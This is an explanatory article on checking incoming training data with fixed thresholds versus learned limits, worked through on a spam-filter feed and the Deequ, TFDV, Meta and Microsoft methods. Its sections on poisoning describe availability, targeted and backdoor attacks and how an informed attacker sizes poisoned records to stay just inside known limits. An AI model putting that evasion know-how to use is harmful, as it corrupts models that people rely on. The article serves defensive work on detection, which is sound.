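# Fixed thresholds and adaptive detection for catching poisoned or drifting training data

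## How training data is checked on arrival, and what can be wrong with it

Data validation is the checking of new data before a machine learning model learns from it. It matters most where operators retrain a model often. A spam filter or a recommender system, for example, goes out of date as the world changes, so its operator retrains it every few hours or days on the records that have come in since. Nobody can read all those records, so a program has to decide whether they are fit to learn from. Broadly, the program can use either fixed thresholds, which are limits an engineer sets in advance, such as "no more than 5% missing values", or an adaptive detector, which works out from earlier data what is normal and flags departures from it. How far either can be trusted depends a good deal on what has gone wrong with the data.

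A batch here is one delivery of records, which the check accepts, holds for a person to look at, or rejects. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes how this works at Google, where each new batch triggers a run of the pipeline. One component computes statistics over the batch, and another compares them with a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. An anomaly sends an alert to the engineer on call. A sound batch goes on to the training algorithm, and the resulting model goes into service. Practitioners in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how prototypes become running systems, described checks that halt the whole pipeline when bad data could distort a later business decision.

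Operators also test the finished model, but *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), an account of validation at Meta, explains that this is not enough because the test records usually come from the same batch as the training records. If a broken logging program fills a column with −1, it does so in both sets, and the new model passes its test but does badly in service. Engineers often need longer to repair such a bug than the interval between two retrainings. The repair also causes trouble, because a model trained on the broken column then receives correct values that differ from its training data.

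### A feed of 10,000 records

Take a mail provider that retrains its spam filter every night. Each day brings 10,000 labelled records. A record describes one message: its length, its number of links, the age in days of the internet domain that sent it, and a label, "spam" or "legitimate", which comes from the button that the recipient pressed. On an average day 3,000 of the records carry the label "spam", and 200 lack a domain age because the lookup failed. (The figures are invented, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

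A metric is a number computed from a batch. In this feed, the share of missing domain ages is 2%, the share of spam is 30%, and the mean domain age is, say, 1,200 days. A threshold is a limit on a metric. For example, a check might hold the batch if more than 5% of domain ages are missing. A reference is what the check compares the new batch with, such as last week's average.

Suppose the lookup service goes down for three hours. An eighth of the day's records, 1,250, lose their domain age. Adding the usual 2% of the remainder brings the total to 1,425, or about 14%, and the check holds the batch. A half-hour outage leaves about 400 gaps, or 4%, and the batch passes. Whether it should have passed depends on the filter. A miss is a harmful batch that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a harmless batch that it flags. Shankar and colleagues call a batch corrupt if the model retrained on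 it performs worse by a margin that an engineer has chosen, such as a 5% drop in accuracy against the average of the past seven days. Even a large gap does no damage if the model hardly uses the broken column, so the right threshold differs from model to model. The definition doesn't cover records that spoil the filter's verdict on a single sender, because they barely change its overall accuracy.

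Blocking too many batches leaves the operator with a stale model, while blocking too few leaves a broken one. False alarms are easy to underrate. If 10 of a year's 365 batches are harmful, and a check catches 9 of them while flagging only 5% of the other 355, it raises about 18 false alarms, and two alerts in three are wrong. Engineers stop paying attention to alerts that are wrong so often. For this reason Shankar and colleagues judge a check by its precision (the share of alerts that are right) at the setting where its recall (the share of harmful batches it catches) reaches 90%. The check in this example has 90% recall and a precision of one third.

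### Faults, drift and poison

Most bad data comes from accidents. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), a paper on checks for recurring pipelines, gives a jump in missing values and a changed unit of measurement as typical examples. Nothing crashes when these faults occur, but the model's predictions get worse. The same paper cites a case at Google in which fixing one such fault raised app installs by 2%. Missing values can be especially hard to notice because software commonly fills the gaps with a default. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on an Amazon tool, warns that a badly chosen default changes the model's predictions. In the mail feed, the lookup service might start reporting domain age in hours instead of days. The mean would jump from 1,200 to 28,800, but every value would still be a non-negative whole number and none would be missing, so a check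 on types and gaps would pass them all.

Drift is a change in the data that nobody intends as harm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) classifies drift by its effect on what the model has learned. Let x be a record's inputs and y its label. Their joint probability is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can change. If only p(x) changes, the drift is "virtual". For example, shops send more newsletters in December and the mean number of links rises from 2 to 4, but recipients still judge each kind of message the same way. The old filter still works, though a check on the inputs may well raise an alarm. If p(y | x) changes, the drift is "real", and the filter's rules are out of date. Suppose the feed holds 300 parcel notices a day, 10% of which are spam. If fraudsters start to copy the notices exactly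 and 90% of the 300 are now spam, no metric on the inputs changes, but the share of spam in the feed rises by 2.4 percentage points, or 240 records a day.

The share of each label can also change on its own. Suppose a network of hijacked computers starts sending spam, and spam rises from 30% to 40% of the feed, though spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. This also changes the relation between inputs and labels. The odds of spam rise from 3:7 to 4:6, a factor of about 1.56, so a message that previously had a 50% chance of being spam now has a 61% chance.

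Drift also varies in speed. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish sudden drift from incremental drift, in which the data pass through intermediate states, and from gradual drift, in which old and new kinds of record alternate and the new kind grows more frequent. The two slow forms may produce the same daily average. If the mean number of links per message climbs steadily from 2 to 4 over twenty days, it is 2.5 on the fifth day, whether every sender has added a few links or a quarter of the messages already follow the new pattern.

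Poisoning is deliberate: NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training records. Its taxonomy sorts these attacks by aim. An availability attack degrades the model for everyone. For example, an attacker might send 300 messages full of ordinary business words to accounts it owns and mark them all as spam, so that the filter starts blocking legitimate business mail. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on spam filters in 2008. A targeted attack changes how the model classifies a few chosen cases. An attacker might send 20 near-copies of a forged bank letter, all marked "legitimate", so that the filter lets the real forgery through the next week. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger. If an attacker puts an odd phrase into 50 otherwise typical spam messages and marks them "legitimate",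 the filter learns to let the phrase through but treats all other mail as before. A backdoor requires control over the data both in training and in use, which spammers have because they write the mail.

Some of these attacks are easier to detect than others. According to NIST, availability attacks usually show up in a model's ordinary performance figures, while targeted ones are "notoriously challenging to defend against". Such attacks have also happened outside laboratories. NIST lists attacks on Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier, and an incident at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family until the system misclassified it. In both cases the attackers relied on the operator updating the model with whatever data arrived.

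A careless reader who presses the wrong button can produce a record identical to a poisoned one. Korycki and Krawczyk stress that, unlike someone making random errors, an attacker deliberately picks records that do damage while escaping detection.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The usual model of the attacker comes from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). The attacker adds εn poisoned records to n clean ones, where ε is the poison fraction. With 10,000 clean records and 500 poisoned ones, ε is 5%, and the poison makes up 4.8% of the batch of 10,500. The attacker can add records, which may only require opening a user account, but cannot alter other people's records, which would require breaking into the system.

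Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that the attacker fully knows the defence and the clean data. They give two reasons. Security engineers have held since the nineteenth century that a defence should not depend on its own secrecy, and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details from outside. The mail provider's attacker, for example, could send the same test message to its own account every morning. If the verdict doesn't change after a day of heavy poisoning, the provider has probably held the batch, and the attacker can try a smaller dose. NIST calls attacks with little or no inside knowledge the most practical ones, but says analysts study the fully informed attacker to test a system against the worst case. An adaptive adversary, then, is one who knows or infers the check and chooses its data to pass.

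An attacker who knows the provider's limits can get more bad records past them. Suppose a usual batch has 10,000 records, 3,000 of them spam, and the provider holds any batch in which spam falls below 25%. An attacker who doesn't know the limit might add 3,000 messages marked "legitimate", which lowers spam to 23%, and lose them all when the batch is held. One who knows the limit can add 2,000, which lowers spam to exactly 25%. If the provider also holds any batch more than 5% larger than usual, the attacker can add only 500. And an attacker with only 100 accounts, each sending one report a day, can add at most 100 records a day, however loose the limits are. The strength of an attack therefore depends on both how many bad records the checks let through and how much of the feed the attacker can fill.

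### Batches and single records

Some checks look at records one at a time. An upper limit on domain age catches the change from days to hours in the first record, because no internet domain is 28,800 days (79 years) old. Steinhardt and colleagues study a statistical version, which drops every record too far from the average of its class and trains on the rest. NIST describes a more laborious check, which leaves out any record that lowers the model's accuracy when added.

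A single record, however, has no spam share and cannot drift. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a detector that reacted to individual records would respond to every trace of noise, so it has to work on groups. But a few bad records can distort the statistics of a group. Ten corrupt records with a domain age of a million days raise the mean of 10,000 records from 1,200 to about 2,200, enough to stop a batch from which the spam filter might have learned well. A record check would discard only those ten, while a batch check holds back all 10,000. The two checks are easy to combine, and the number of records discarded each day is a useful metric for the batch check.

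### Three choices behind "fixed" and "adaptive"

An engineer can make three decisions about a check separately, although the usual contrast between fixed and adaptive checks treats them as one. The first is whether to set the limit by judgement or compute it from past data. The second is whether the reference is frozen, taken once from trusted data and changed only on purpose, or rolling, recomputed from the latest accepted batches. The third is whether to judge each batch by itself or carry deviations over from one batch to the next. Four simple checks on the mail feed show that these choices can be combined freely.

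| Check | Limit | Reference | Carries deviations over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold if more than 5% of domain ages are missing | set | frozen | no |
| Hold if the spam share differs from yesterday's by more than 2 points | set | rolling | no |
| Hold if the spam share lies more than 3 standard deviations from the mean of the last seven accepted days | learned | rolling | no |
| Add up each day's excess over the average spam share of 60 inspected days; hold if the total passes its highest value in those 60 days | learned | frozen | yes |

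The cap on missing values uses a fixed number, 5, in place of reference data. The seven-day band follows a formula from Shankar and colleagues, who let the limits move with the data because static bounds go out of date. The band also allows for regular differences between weekdays and weekends. Suppose spam makes up 29% of the feed on weekdays and 32.5% at weekends, when offices send less mail. Any seven days in a row then have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the band runs from 25.3% to 34.7% and includes both values. The comparison with yesterday falsely flags every Saturday and every Monday, or two days in seven.

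The labels "fixed" and "adaptive" don't fit the comparison with yesterday or the running total neatly. The comparison with yesterday has a fixed limit of 2 points, but the spam share it permits moves every day, so a rise of half a point a day can add ten points in twenty days without ever breaking the limit. The running total's limit came from past data, but today's data can't change that limit or the average behind it. In the last column, carrying deviations over means more than using old batches. The seven-day band uses seven of them, but yesterday's excess becomes part of today's normal. The running total keeps the excess, and daily shortfalls reduce the total, though never below zero. The Page-Hinkley test, one of the drift detectors that Korycki and Krawczyk survey, also accumulates differences before comparing them with a threshold.

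Steinhardt and colleagues call a defence "data-dependent" if poisoned data can influence what it accepts, and "fixed" if it can't. By their definitions, the comparison with yesterday is data-dependent, despite its hand-set limit, and the running total is fixed.

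## The case for thresholds set in advance

Amazon and Google have each released a tool that lets engineers describe sound data in advance and then checks every new batch against that description. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, present Amazon's tool, Deequ, as a way of writing "unit tests" for data, like the small automatic tests that programmers write for each piece of a program. Google's tool is TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV). Both are declarative, which means that the engineer states what must hold and the tool works out which metrics to compute.

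### Rules as tests for data

Schelter and colleagues use the logs of a video service as their example. Its engineers might require that every record contains a customer number, that the priority column holds only "hi" or "lo", that no count is negative, and that every viewing starts before it ends. They can also use outside information, for instance by querying another system for the number of films the service offers and rejecting logs that mention more titles. Deequ turns each requirement into a metric with a condition attached. Completeness is the share of records in which a column has a value, so "every record has a title" becomes completeness(title) = 1. In the paper's sample output, this rule passes but the priority rule fails, and the output shows that only 83.3% of records have an allowed priority. The engineer decides beforehand whether a failure counts as a warning or an error.

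Deequ calculates uniqueness by dividing the number of values that occur exactly once by the number of different values. Suppose each record in the mail provider's feed had a message number, and a delivery job sent 1,000 of a day's 10,000 records twice. Then 9,000 of the 10,000 different numbers would occur once, and uniqueness would fall from 1 to 0.9.

A threshold's sensitivity also depends on which records the tool counts. Deequ can compute a metric for the newest records alone or for the whole growing dataset, but a rule on the whole dataset soon becomes insensitive. After 100 ordinary days, the mail feed holds a million records, 20,000 of them without a domain age. If half of the next day's records lack one, the share missing across the whole dataset rises only from 2% to about 2.5%, which is still below a 5% cap.

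TFDV keeps its rules in a schema, which lists each column's type, the minimum share of records that must contain it, and its allowed values. In an example from TensorFlow's documentation, an unlisted value, "Prcard", appears in a payment column in fewer than 1% of records. TFDV reports the value, and the engineer either adds it to the schema or fixes the data.

Both tools can also compare two batches. For columns with a limited set of values, TFDV uses the L-infinity distance, the largest change in the share of any one value:

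L∞(P, Q) = max over v of |P(v) − Q(v)|

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the shares of value v in the two batches. In TensorFlow's example, the share of cash payments differs by 0.044 between two datasets, which exceeds the limit of 0.01. The measure is easy to read, but it can miss a large change that is spread over many values. Suppose a column names 100 countries, each with 1% of the records. If 50 of them vanish and the other 50 double, every share changes by one percentage point. The distance is 0.01, so the batch passes even though half of the records have moved to different countries. For numeric columns, TFDV uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions.

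### Three rules for the mail feed

*Auto-Validate by-History* points out that most rules in Deequ and TFDV have the same form, lower limit ≤ metric ≤ upper limit, and that a batch passes only if it satisfies all of them. The mail provider might write these three:

- 0.95 ≤ completeness(domain age) ≤ 1
- 1 ≤ share of recorded domain ages that lie between 0 and 20,000 days ≤ 1
- 0 ≤ L∞(today's labels, labels of an inspected week) ≤ 0.05

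The middle rule allows no exceptions because the oldest internet domains date from 1985 and won't be 20,000 days old until 2039. With only two labels, the L-infinity distance is the change in the share of spam, so if spam made up 30% of the inspected week, the last rule accepts any share from 25% to 35%.

| Metric and limits | Ordinary Tuesday | Lookup reports hours | Three-hour outage, gaps filled with 0 |
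|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of domain age, 0.95 to 1 | 0.979 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Share of ages in range, exactly 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Distance between labels, 0 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result | accept | hold | accept |

On the ordinary Tuesday, 210 domain ages are missing and 29% of the mail is spam, so the batch passes every check. For the second batch, the lookup service has switched from reporting ages in days to hours. Because 20,000 hours is only 833 days, any domain older than that now exceeds the upper limit of 20,000. If 45% of the mail comes from such domains, 45% of the ages fall outside the range. The provider holds the batch, and the engineer on call can see immediately which column to check.

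The last batch is also faulty, but it passes. Software has replaced its 1,425 missing domain ages with zeros, and zero is a valid age for a domain registered that morning. Spammers often use new domains, so the filter has probably learned to treat them as a sign of spam. It now trains on perhaps a thousand legitimate messages that seem to come from domains registered the same day. An engineer who had foreseen this could have capped the share of zeros at, say, 1%.

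### Why engineers want them

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper, argues that errors in the input can cancel the gains from a better algorithm, so a company should treat its data as a production asset, like its code. On this view, the people who know the data should write down what each column should contain before errors appear, just as programmers write down what a program should do before it fails.

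Fixed thresholds have the practical advantage of working from the first day. A detector that compares each batch with earlier ones has nothing to compare the first batch with. Shankar and colleagues found that their own detector at Meta needed at least a week before its alerts were meaningful, and that before then such methods raised alarms more or less at random. For that first week, they suggest simpler checks with fixed cut-offs, such as an alert when completeness drops by 30%.

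Rules can also include facts that are missing from past data or wrong in it. Suppose the lookup service has written −1 for unknown domains since it was installed. About 2% of the ages in every past batch from the provider will be −1, and a detector trained on those batches will treat −1 as normal. An engineer who knows that an age can't be negative will write the range rule and find the fault the first time it runs.

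Engineers can also read a fixed threshold and track changes to it. TensorFlow advises developers to keep the schema under version control, like their code, so anyone can find out who raised a limit and when. Deequ's release notes on Ecosyste.ms list support in version 2.0.12 for rules written in DQDL, a language made for that purpose. When a rule fails, the engineer sees the column, the limit and the value that broke it. According to Shankar and colleagues, engineers at Meta asked for alerts they could trace to a broken column, since a single bug usually breaks a single column.

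The most important advantage of a preset limit against an adversary is that a sender cannot move it. The 5% cap on missing ages stays at 5% whatever data arrives, which makes it what Steinhardt and colleagues call a fixed defence. But not every check an engineer can write in these tools is fixed. According to TensorFlow's guide, TFDV checks drift between consecutive days of data, so yesterday's senders supply the reference for today's check. An engineer may well loosen even a fixed limit if the same unusual data sets off the alarm every morning. And an attacker who cannot move a limit may still be able to do harm with data that stays within it.

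### Letting a program write the rules

Few people want to write rules for hundreds of columns, so both tools can draft them. Deequ profiles a sample of the data and applies simple heuristics. If a column has no gaps in the sample, Deequ suggests requiring every value to be present. If it has some gaps, Deequ estimates a confidence interval for the true share of values present and suggests the lower end as the minimum. If a text column contains only a few different values, Deequ suggests allowing only those.

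That last suggestion would cause false alarms on the mail feed. In a sample of 10,000 records with 98% of domain ages present, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) = 0.0014. A 95% interval therefore starts at 0.98 − 1.96 × 0.0014, or about 97.7%, and the drafted rule would hold any batch with more than about 227 gaps. If the true rate of gaps is 2% and never changes, batches would exceed this limit by chance on 2.5% of days, or nine times a year. In practice the lookup service works better on some days than others, so the alarms would be more frequent. The interval measures only how precisely one sample estimates the rate in its source. It doesn't account for daily variation in that rate, which the engineer may know from experience.

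Schelter and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may not hold for future data, and they expect a person to select and check them. TFDV's automatic schema uses deliberately cautious heuristics to avoid fitting one dataset too closely, and TensorFlow also strongly advises developers to review the result.

A column's name can help when its values are misleading. In a small sample, no two messages may have the same length, and a program that looks only at the values might suggest a rule that lengths must be unique. Schelter and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 2,453 column descriptions from open-source projects such as WordPress, so that Deequ can predict from a column's name, table and type whether a uniqueness rule makes sense. A language model could presumably draft rules from names and descriptions too. It could easily write the rule that a domain's age cannot be negative,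 but any rule about how often this particular lookup service fails would be a guess.

A program can also learn the limits from earlier batches. According to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, Deequ includes algorithms that propose thresholds from past metrics. In the video example, one rule issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the earlier mean, and an error if it is more than four. *Auto-Validate by-History* has a program choose both the metrics and the limits, subject to a cap on false alarms, though an engineer can read and approve the resulting rules.

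### The alert that engineers silenced

Meta's experience is the best evidence against hand-set limits. The company already had schema checks and constraints like those in Deequ and TFDV, but Shankar and colleagues report that these didn't pick out the failures that hurt its models. Engineers also had to list the columns and their constraints themselves, and they couldn't keep this up as the data changed and team members left.

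Meta therefore encouraged its teams to use a simpler alert, which notified the engineer on call if the completeness of any column dropped by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some found they could improve its precision by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took too much work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

Even so large a drop is a poor warning sign, partly because a model hardly uses many of its columns and partly because there are so many of them. The datasets in the Meta study have at least 20,000 each. Suppose a harmless drop of 30% is so rare that any given column has one on only one day in 10,000. With 20,000 columns, that still makes two false alerts a day on average. The alerts may also come in clusters, because many columns record nearly the same thing, such as whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds or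 five. If one of these goes wrong, the others probably do too.

Yet the same threshold would be too lax for the mail feed. Before anyone fills the gaps, the three-hour outage lowers the completeness of domain age from 98% to about 86%, a relative drop of 12.5%. The lookup service would have to fail for more than seven hours to trigger a 30% alert.

In a later version, Shankar and colleagues compared each column's completeness with its average over the previous seven days. A column that usually has a value in 90% of records now counted as broken below 63%, and one usually filled in 10% of records counted as broken below 7%. Each broken column added to a score for the whole batch, with more weight given to columns that are normally well filled. Engineers preferred one threshold for every column, which again led to many false alarms. They spent several months tuning it and found that the best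 value differed considerably between datasets.

We can learn little about frozen references from this second failure, because the later version combined a set limit with a rolling reference. The method that failed at Meta applied a single guessed number to thousands of columns that had little in common. Shankar and colleagues think a simple completeness rule may be better for a pipeline with only a few columns. The mail provider has only four, so it could reasonably set a limit for each.

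### Facts and guesses

The 5-point limit on the spam share will go out of date much sooner than the 20,000-day limit on domain age, though the two look alike in a schema. Suppose the true share of spam grows by half a percentage point a month from its starting level of 30%. After ten months it reaches 35%, and from then on the provider holds nearly every batch. An engineer will probably raise the upper limit to 45%. On a day with 3,600 spam messages, a labelling fault could then mark 900 legitimate messages as spam without breaking the rule.

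Shankar and colleagues point out that some columns, such as a total number of views, can only go up, so any fixed ceiling on their mean will eventually be wrong. *Auto-Validate by-History* adds that people find such limits hard to choose. An engineer has to foresee, for example, that online traffic varies with the hour and the day of the week, and also has to understand the statistical distance that the rule uses. According to TensorFlow, developers should likewise expect to find TFDV's drift limits by repeated experiment.

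A rule against negative ages, on the other hand, comes from what the column means, so legitimate changes in the senders or their habits cannot make it out of date. If the meaning changes, because someone has switched from days to hours, the provider wants an alarm. Such rules also avoid the problem that defeated Meta's alert, which was that false alarms add up across columns. If each of 20,000 columns has a rule that correct data never breaks, there are no false reports of bad values.

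Lists of allowed values fall between the two. *Auto-Validate by-History* describes a case at Amazon in which a language column changed from "en-gb" to "en-GB", leaving both spellings in the column and causing programs later in the pipeline to malfunction. A list would have caught the new spelling in the first batch. But this kind of list will also flag a new payment card that customers are using properly, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

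Even with a reliable rule, such as that ages can't be negative, the provider has to decide how many violations justify holding a batch. If one record in 10,000 has a negative age, the provider can find it with TFDV's record-by-record check, drop it and train on the rest. If 4,000 records break the rule, dropping them all would leave a very different batch. The limit has to fall somewhere between one and 4,000, and the meaning of "age" doesn't determine where.

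The larger weakness is that most faults don't contradict any fact. Shankar and colleagues call schema checks necessary but not sufficient, and observe that most pipelines use them and still suffer many corruptions. In the mail feed, the 1,425 zeros are all possible ages and the 900 wrong labels are all allowed labels, so only a limit on how many of them a batch may contain can stop either fault.

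## The case for limits learned from past batches

A limit learned from past batches can catch the 1,425 zeros even if nobody foresaw the fault, and even though zero is a legal age. The mean domain age in the mail feed is about 1,200 days. Suppose the daily mean had a standard deviation of 20 days over the past week. The zeros lower the mean to 1,029, more than eight standard deviations below its usual level, so a check based on last week's values can hold the batch.

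The simplest such check is a rolling limit, like the seven-day band on the spam share. Let Q(t) be the value of a metric on day t. Shankar and colleagues accept the batch if

m − z·s ≤ Q(t) ≤ m + z·s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the last seven values, Q(t−1) to Q(t−7), and z is a number that the engineer chooses. With z = 3, the mean domain age may lie anywhere from 1,140 to 1,260.

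The engineer still sets z by hand, but the same z can serve columns that behave differently, whereas Meta's alert on a 30% drop did not adjust to each column. If a column's completeness swings between 40% and 60% from day to day, its limits will be wide. If domain age is present in 98% of records, give or take 0.1 percentage points, its limits run from 97.7% to 98.3%. The half-hour outage, which left 4% of the ages missing and stayed under the hand-set cap of 5%, would then raise an alarm. This could be a false alarm, since the filter may work well without those ages.

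Seven values are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. If a metric follows a bell curve and its true mean and standard deviation are known, a harmless day falls outside three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, or about once a year. When both are estimated from the last seven days, the rate is about 4%, or 15 days a year, because the metric varies unusually little in some weeks, which makes the limits too narrow. With 28 days, the rate drops to about 0.7%.

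One odd day has the opposite effect. Suppose the engineer looks into the half-hour outage, finds the filter unharmed, and accepts the batch. The past week then has six days at 98% and one at 96%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a lower limit of 95.6%. A second half-hour outage that week would also produce a reading of 96% and pass unnoticed.

At Meta, Shankar and colleagues tried rolling limits on whole datasets. They measured how many standard deviations each column had moved, set the small movements to zero, and averaged the rest into one score for the batch. Without the zeroing, the method performed very badly because normal variation across thousands of columns hid the few that had really changed. Completeness worked better than the other metrics they tried, perhaps because a few extreme values can shift a mean without hurting the model. The method still raised many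 false alarms when they set it to catch most of the harmful batches.

### Comparing whole distributions

Some faults change neither the mean nor the completeness of a column. If a bug replaced every domain age with the column's average, the mean would stay at 1,200 and no value would be missing. A two-sample test can find this kind of fault because it compares all the values in the new batch with all those in a reference.

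The best-known is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of records whose value is at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 60% of the feed's domains are normally younger than 1,200 days, the averaging bug moves all of them to exactly 1,200, and D is 0.6. The Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the two curves, which equals the average distance the values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is therefore in the column's units. When the lookup service switches from days to hours, the mean rises from 1,200 to 28,800 and the Wasserstein distance is 27,600.

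To decide whether a gap is large, a test usually computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this big if both batches came from the same source. In large batches, even trivial gaps can be statistically significant. For two batches of n records each, a gap D in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 records, 0.019 for 10,000 and 0.0019 for a million. A provider with a million messages a day would get an alarm if the share of mail from young domains moved by 0.3 percentage points, which could hardly affect a spam filter.

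The threshold shrinks as the batch grows because chance variation averages out, but real differences between days remain. Tuesday's mail never comes from quite the same mixture of senders as Monday's, so with enough records the test will reject every batch. The p-value shows only that the two days differ, which the provider could have assumed.

A better approach is to set the limit on the distance itself, using past batches to learn how far apart ordinary days are. If the distance from one day to the next is usually about 0.01 and rarely above 0.015, a distance of 0.03 is worth investigating, however many records the batches contain.

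Shankar and colleagues tried p-values at Meta, counting the share of columns with a p-value below 0.05. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version raised many false alarms, and the Wasserstein version did best of the three they tested. They explain that if 1% of the records are outliers, the largest gap can be big even though the model's performance barely drops.

That explanation holds for Meta's variant of the test, but not for the standard one. Meta's variant reduces each column to 99 percentile values and takes the largest difference between these, so a few extreme values at the top can make the result arbitrarily large. In the standard test, 1% of the records can't move D by more than 0.01. The standard Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to outliers than D: ten corrupt records with a domain age of a million days, in a batch of 10,000, raise it by about 1,000 days and raise D by at most 0.001.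 I would check Meta's ranking of the two tests before relying on it in another implementation.

Computing the p-values was also slow, because the program had to reshuffle the data many times for every column. Shankar and colleagues found this impractical beyond about 10,000 columns.

### Rules with a false-alarm budget

With a rolling limit, the engineer still has to choose which metrics to watch and how wide to make the limits. *Auto-Validate by-History* describes a program built at Microsoft that makes both choices. The engineer supplies only the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and the program writes a few rules for each column based on that column's past runs.

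To set the width, the program needs to know how often a harmless batch will break a given limit. For metrics of any kind it uses Chebyshev's inequality. If a metric has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that it lies at least β away from μ is at most

(σ/β)²

The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of all days lies at least β from the mean, those days alone contribute at least p·β² to the variance, so p·β² cannot exceed σ². This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

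In the paper's example, a column is complete in 90% of records on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A rule that accepts completeness from 0.85 to 0.95 has a margin of 0.05, so at most (0.01/0.05)² = 4% of harmless batches will break it. Doubling the margin to 0.10 lowers the bound to 1%.

Because this guarantee is so general, it requires a wide margin, about 32 standard deviations to bring the bound down to 0.1%. In the example, the rule would then accept any completeness above 58% and miss nearly everything. The program therefore uses tighter bounds where it can. For a distance between two batches, only an increase matters, so it uses a one-sided version of the inequality, which gives the slightly tighter bound σ²/(β² + σ²). For averages over many records, such as a mean or the completeness of a column, it assumes a bell curve, which requires a margin of only 3.3 standard deviations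 for 0.1%.

The weakest step is the assumption that completeness follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this if each record is missing its value independently of the others, but an outage removes hundreds of values at once. Suppose the mail feed has one harmless half-hour outage every 30 days, with completeness at 96% on that day and 98% on all others. The outage day is then 5.4 standard deviations below the mean. Under a bell curve, a day like that would occur less than once in ten million days, but it occurs once in 30, or 3.3% of the time. The bell curve underestimates the frequency by a factor of several hundred thousand, while Chebyshev's bound of 3.4% is nearly exact.

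This doesn't seem to have caused trouble at Microsoft, where the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the target throughout. But 30 past runs are too few to estimate how often a one-in-a-thousand event happens, so a target of 0.1% depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution than on the data.

Once every candidate rule has a bound on its false-alarm rate, the program can choose which rules to use. It takes a sample of the column and damages it in 60 ways, based on ten types of fault that engineers have reported. For instance, it multiplies numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 to imitate a change of units, or overwrites 1%, 50% or all of the values with zeros to imitate missing data. Then it records which of the 60 damaged versions each rule would catch. The false-alarm rate of the chosen rules together is at most the sum of their individual bounds, and the program keeps this sum within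 the budget.

Suppose the budget is 0.1% and there are three candidates for domain age (the figures are invented):

| Rule on | Versions caught | False-alarm bound | Caught per 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 0.04% | 7.5 |
| Median | 21, of which 19 also break the rule on the mean | 0.03% | 7 |
| Completeness | 9, none of which break the other rules | 0.04% | 2.25 |

The program first picks the mean, which catches the most damaged versions for the budget it uses. The median would then add only two new versions, so the program picks completeness next. That uses 0.08% of the budget and leaves no room for the median. This method doesn't always find the best set, but *Auto-Validate by-History* proves that it catches at least about 32% as many damaged versions as the best set would. In practice it picks two or three rules per column, few enough for an engineer to read.

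Trends and weekly cycles need a further step because a fixed mean and standard deviation describe them badly. A website's daily log, for example, might grow from 100,000 rows to 103,000, 105,000 and 106,000. The program uses a standard statistical test to check whether the series is stable. If it isn't, the program replaces each value with its change since the day before, which gives 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000, and learns limits for those changes. For a weekly cycle, it subtracts the value from seven days earlier.

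Comparing each day with the same day a week earlier would help a good deal in the mail feed. The seven-day band on the spam share had to run from 25.3% to 34.7% to cover both weekdays and weekends. If the share otherwise varies by half a point from day to day, the difference between one Tuesday and the next has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. After a Tuesday at 29%, a limit of three standard deviations would allow 26.9% to 31.1% the next Tuesday. But differencing treats steady growth as normal, whatever its cause.

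### The test at Microsoft

The researchers tested the program on data from Microsoft's internal systems. They describe the data as 2,000 production pipelines, but they sampled 2,000 columns, half numeric and half categorical, and followed each through 60 consecutive runs.

For the precision tests, they gave each method 30 past runs of a column and used it to judge whether the next real batch was faulty. Moving this window forward one run at a time produced 30 tests per column and 60,000 in all. They counted every alarm as false because they assumed engineers would already have fixed any serious fault in data this important. To check, they inspected 100 columns by hand and found no faults. That rules out a fault rate above 3% with reasonable confidence, but 3% is still thirty times a false-alarm target of 0.1%. If they missed any faults, correct alarms would have been counted as false, making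 the detectors look less precise than they were.

The researchers had records of very few faults, so they created faults to test recall. They replaced the 31st batch of each column with a different column of similar content from elsewhere in Microsoft's data. They did this 20 times for each of the 2,000 columns, giving 40,000 tests. In a second version, they damaged the real batch using the ten types of fault described above.

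*Auto-Validate by-History* reports that its program had the best combination of precision and recall in both versions, ahead of more than 20 other methods. General-purpose anomaly detectors came closest. Deequ and TFDV, which the researchers ran with recommended settings, had high precision but low recall, meaning their static limits rarely raised false alarms but missed many of the changes.

The result supports learned limits over default ones, but it doesn't show how learned limits compare with rules an engineer has written for a particular column, such as the 20,000-day limit on domain age. The second version also favours the new program, because the program selected its rules by how well they caught the same ten types of fault used in the test. The first version is fairer, but swapping a whole column also resembles one of the ten types, and it is a much cruder fault than an outage that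 affects an eighth of the records. Changes to single digits in numeric columns were among the hardest faults to detect.

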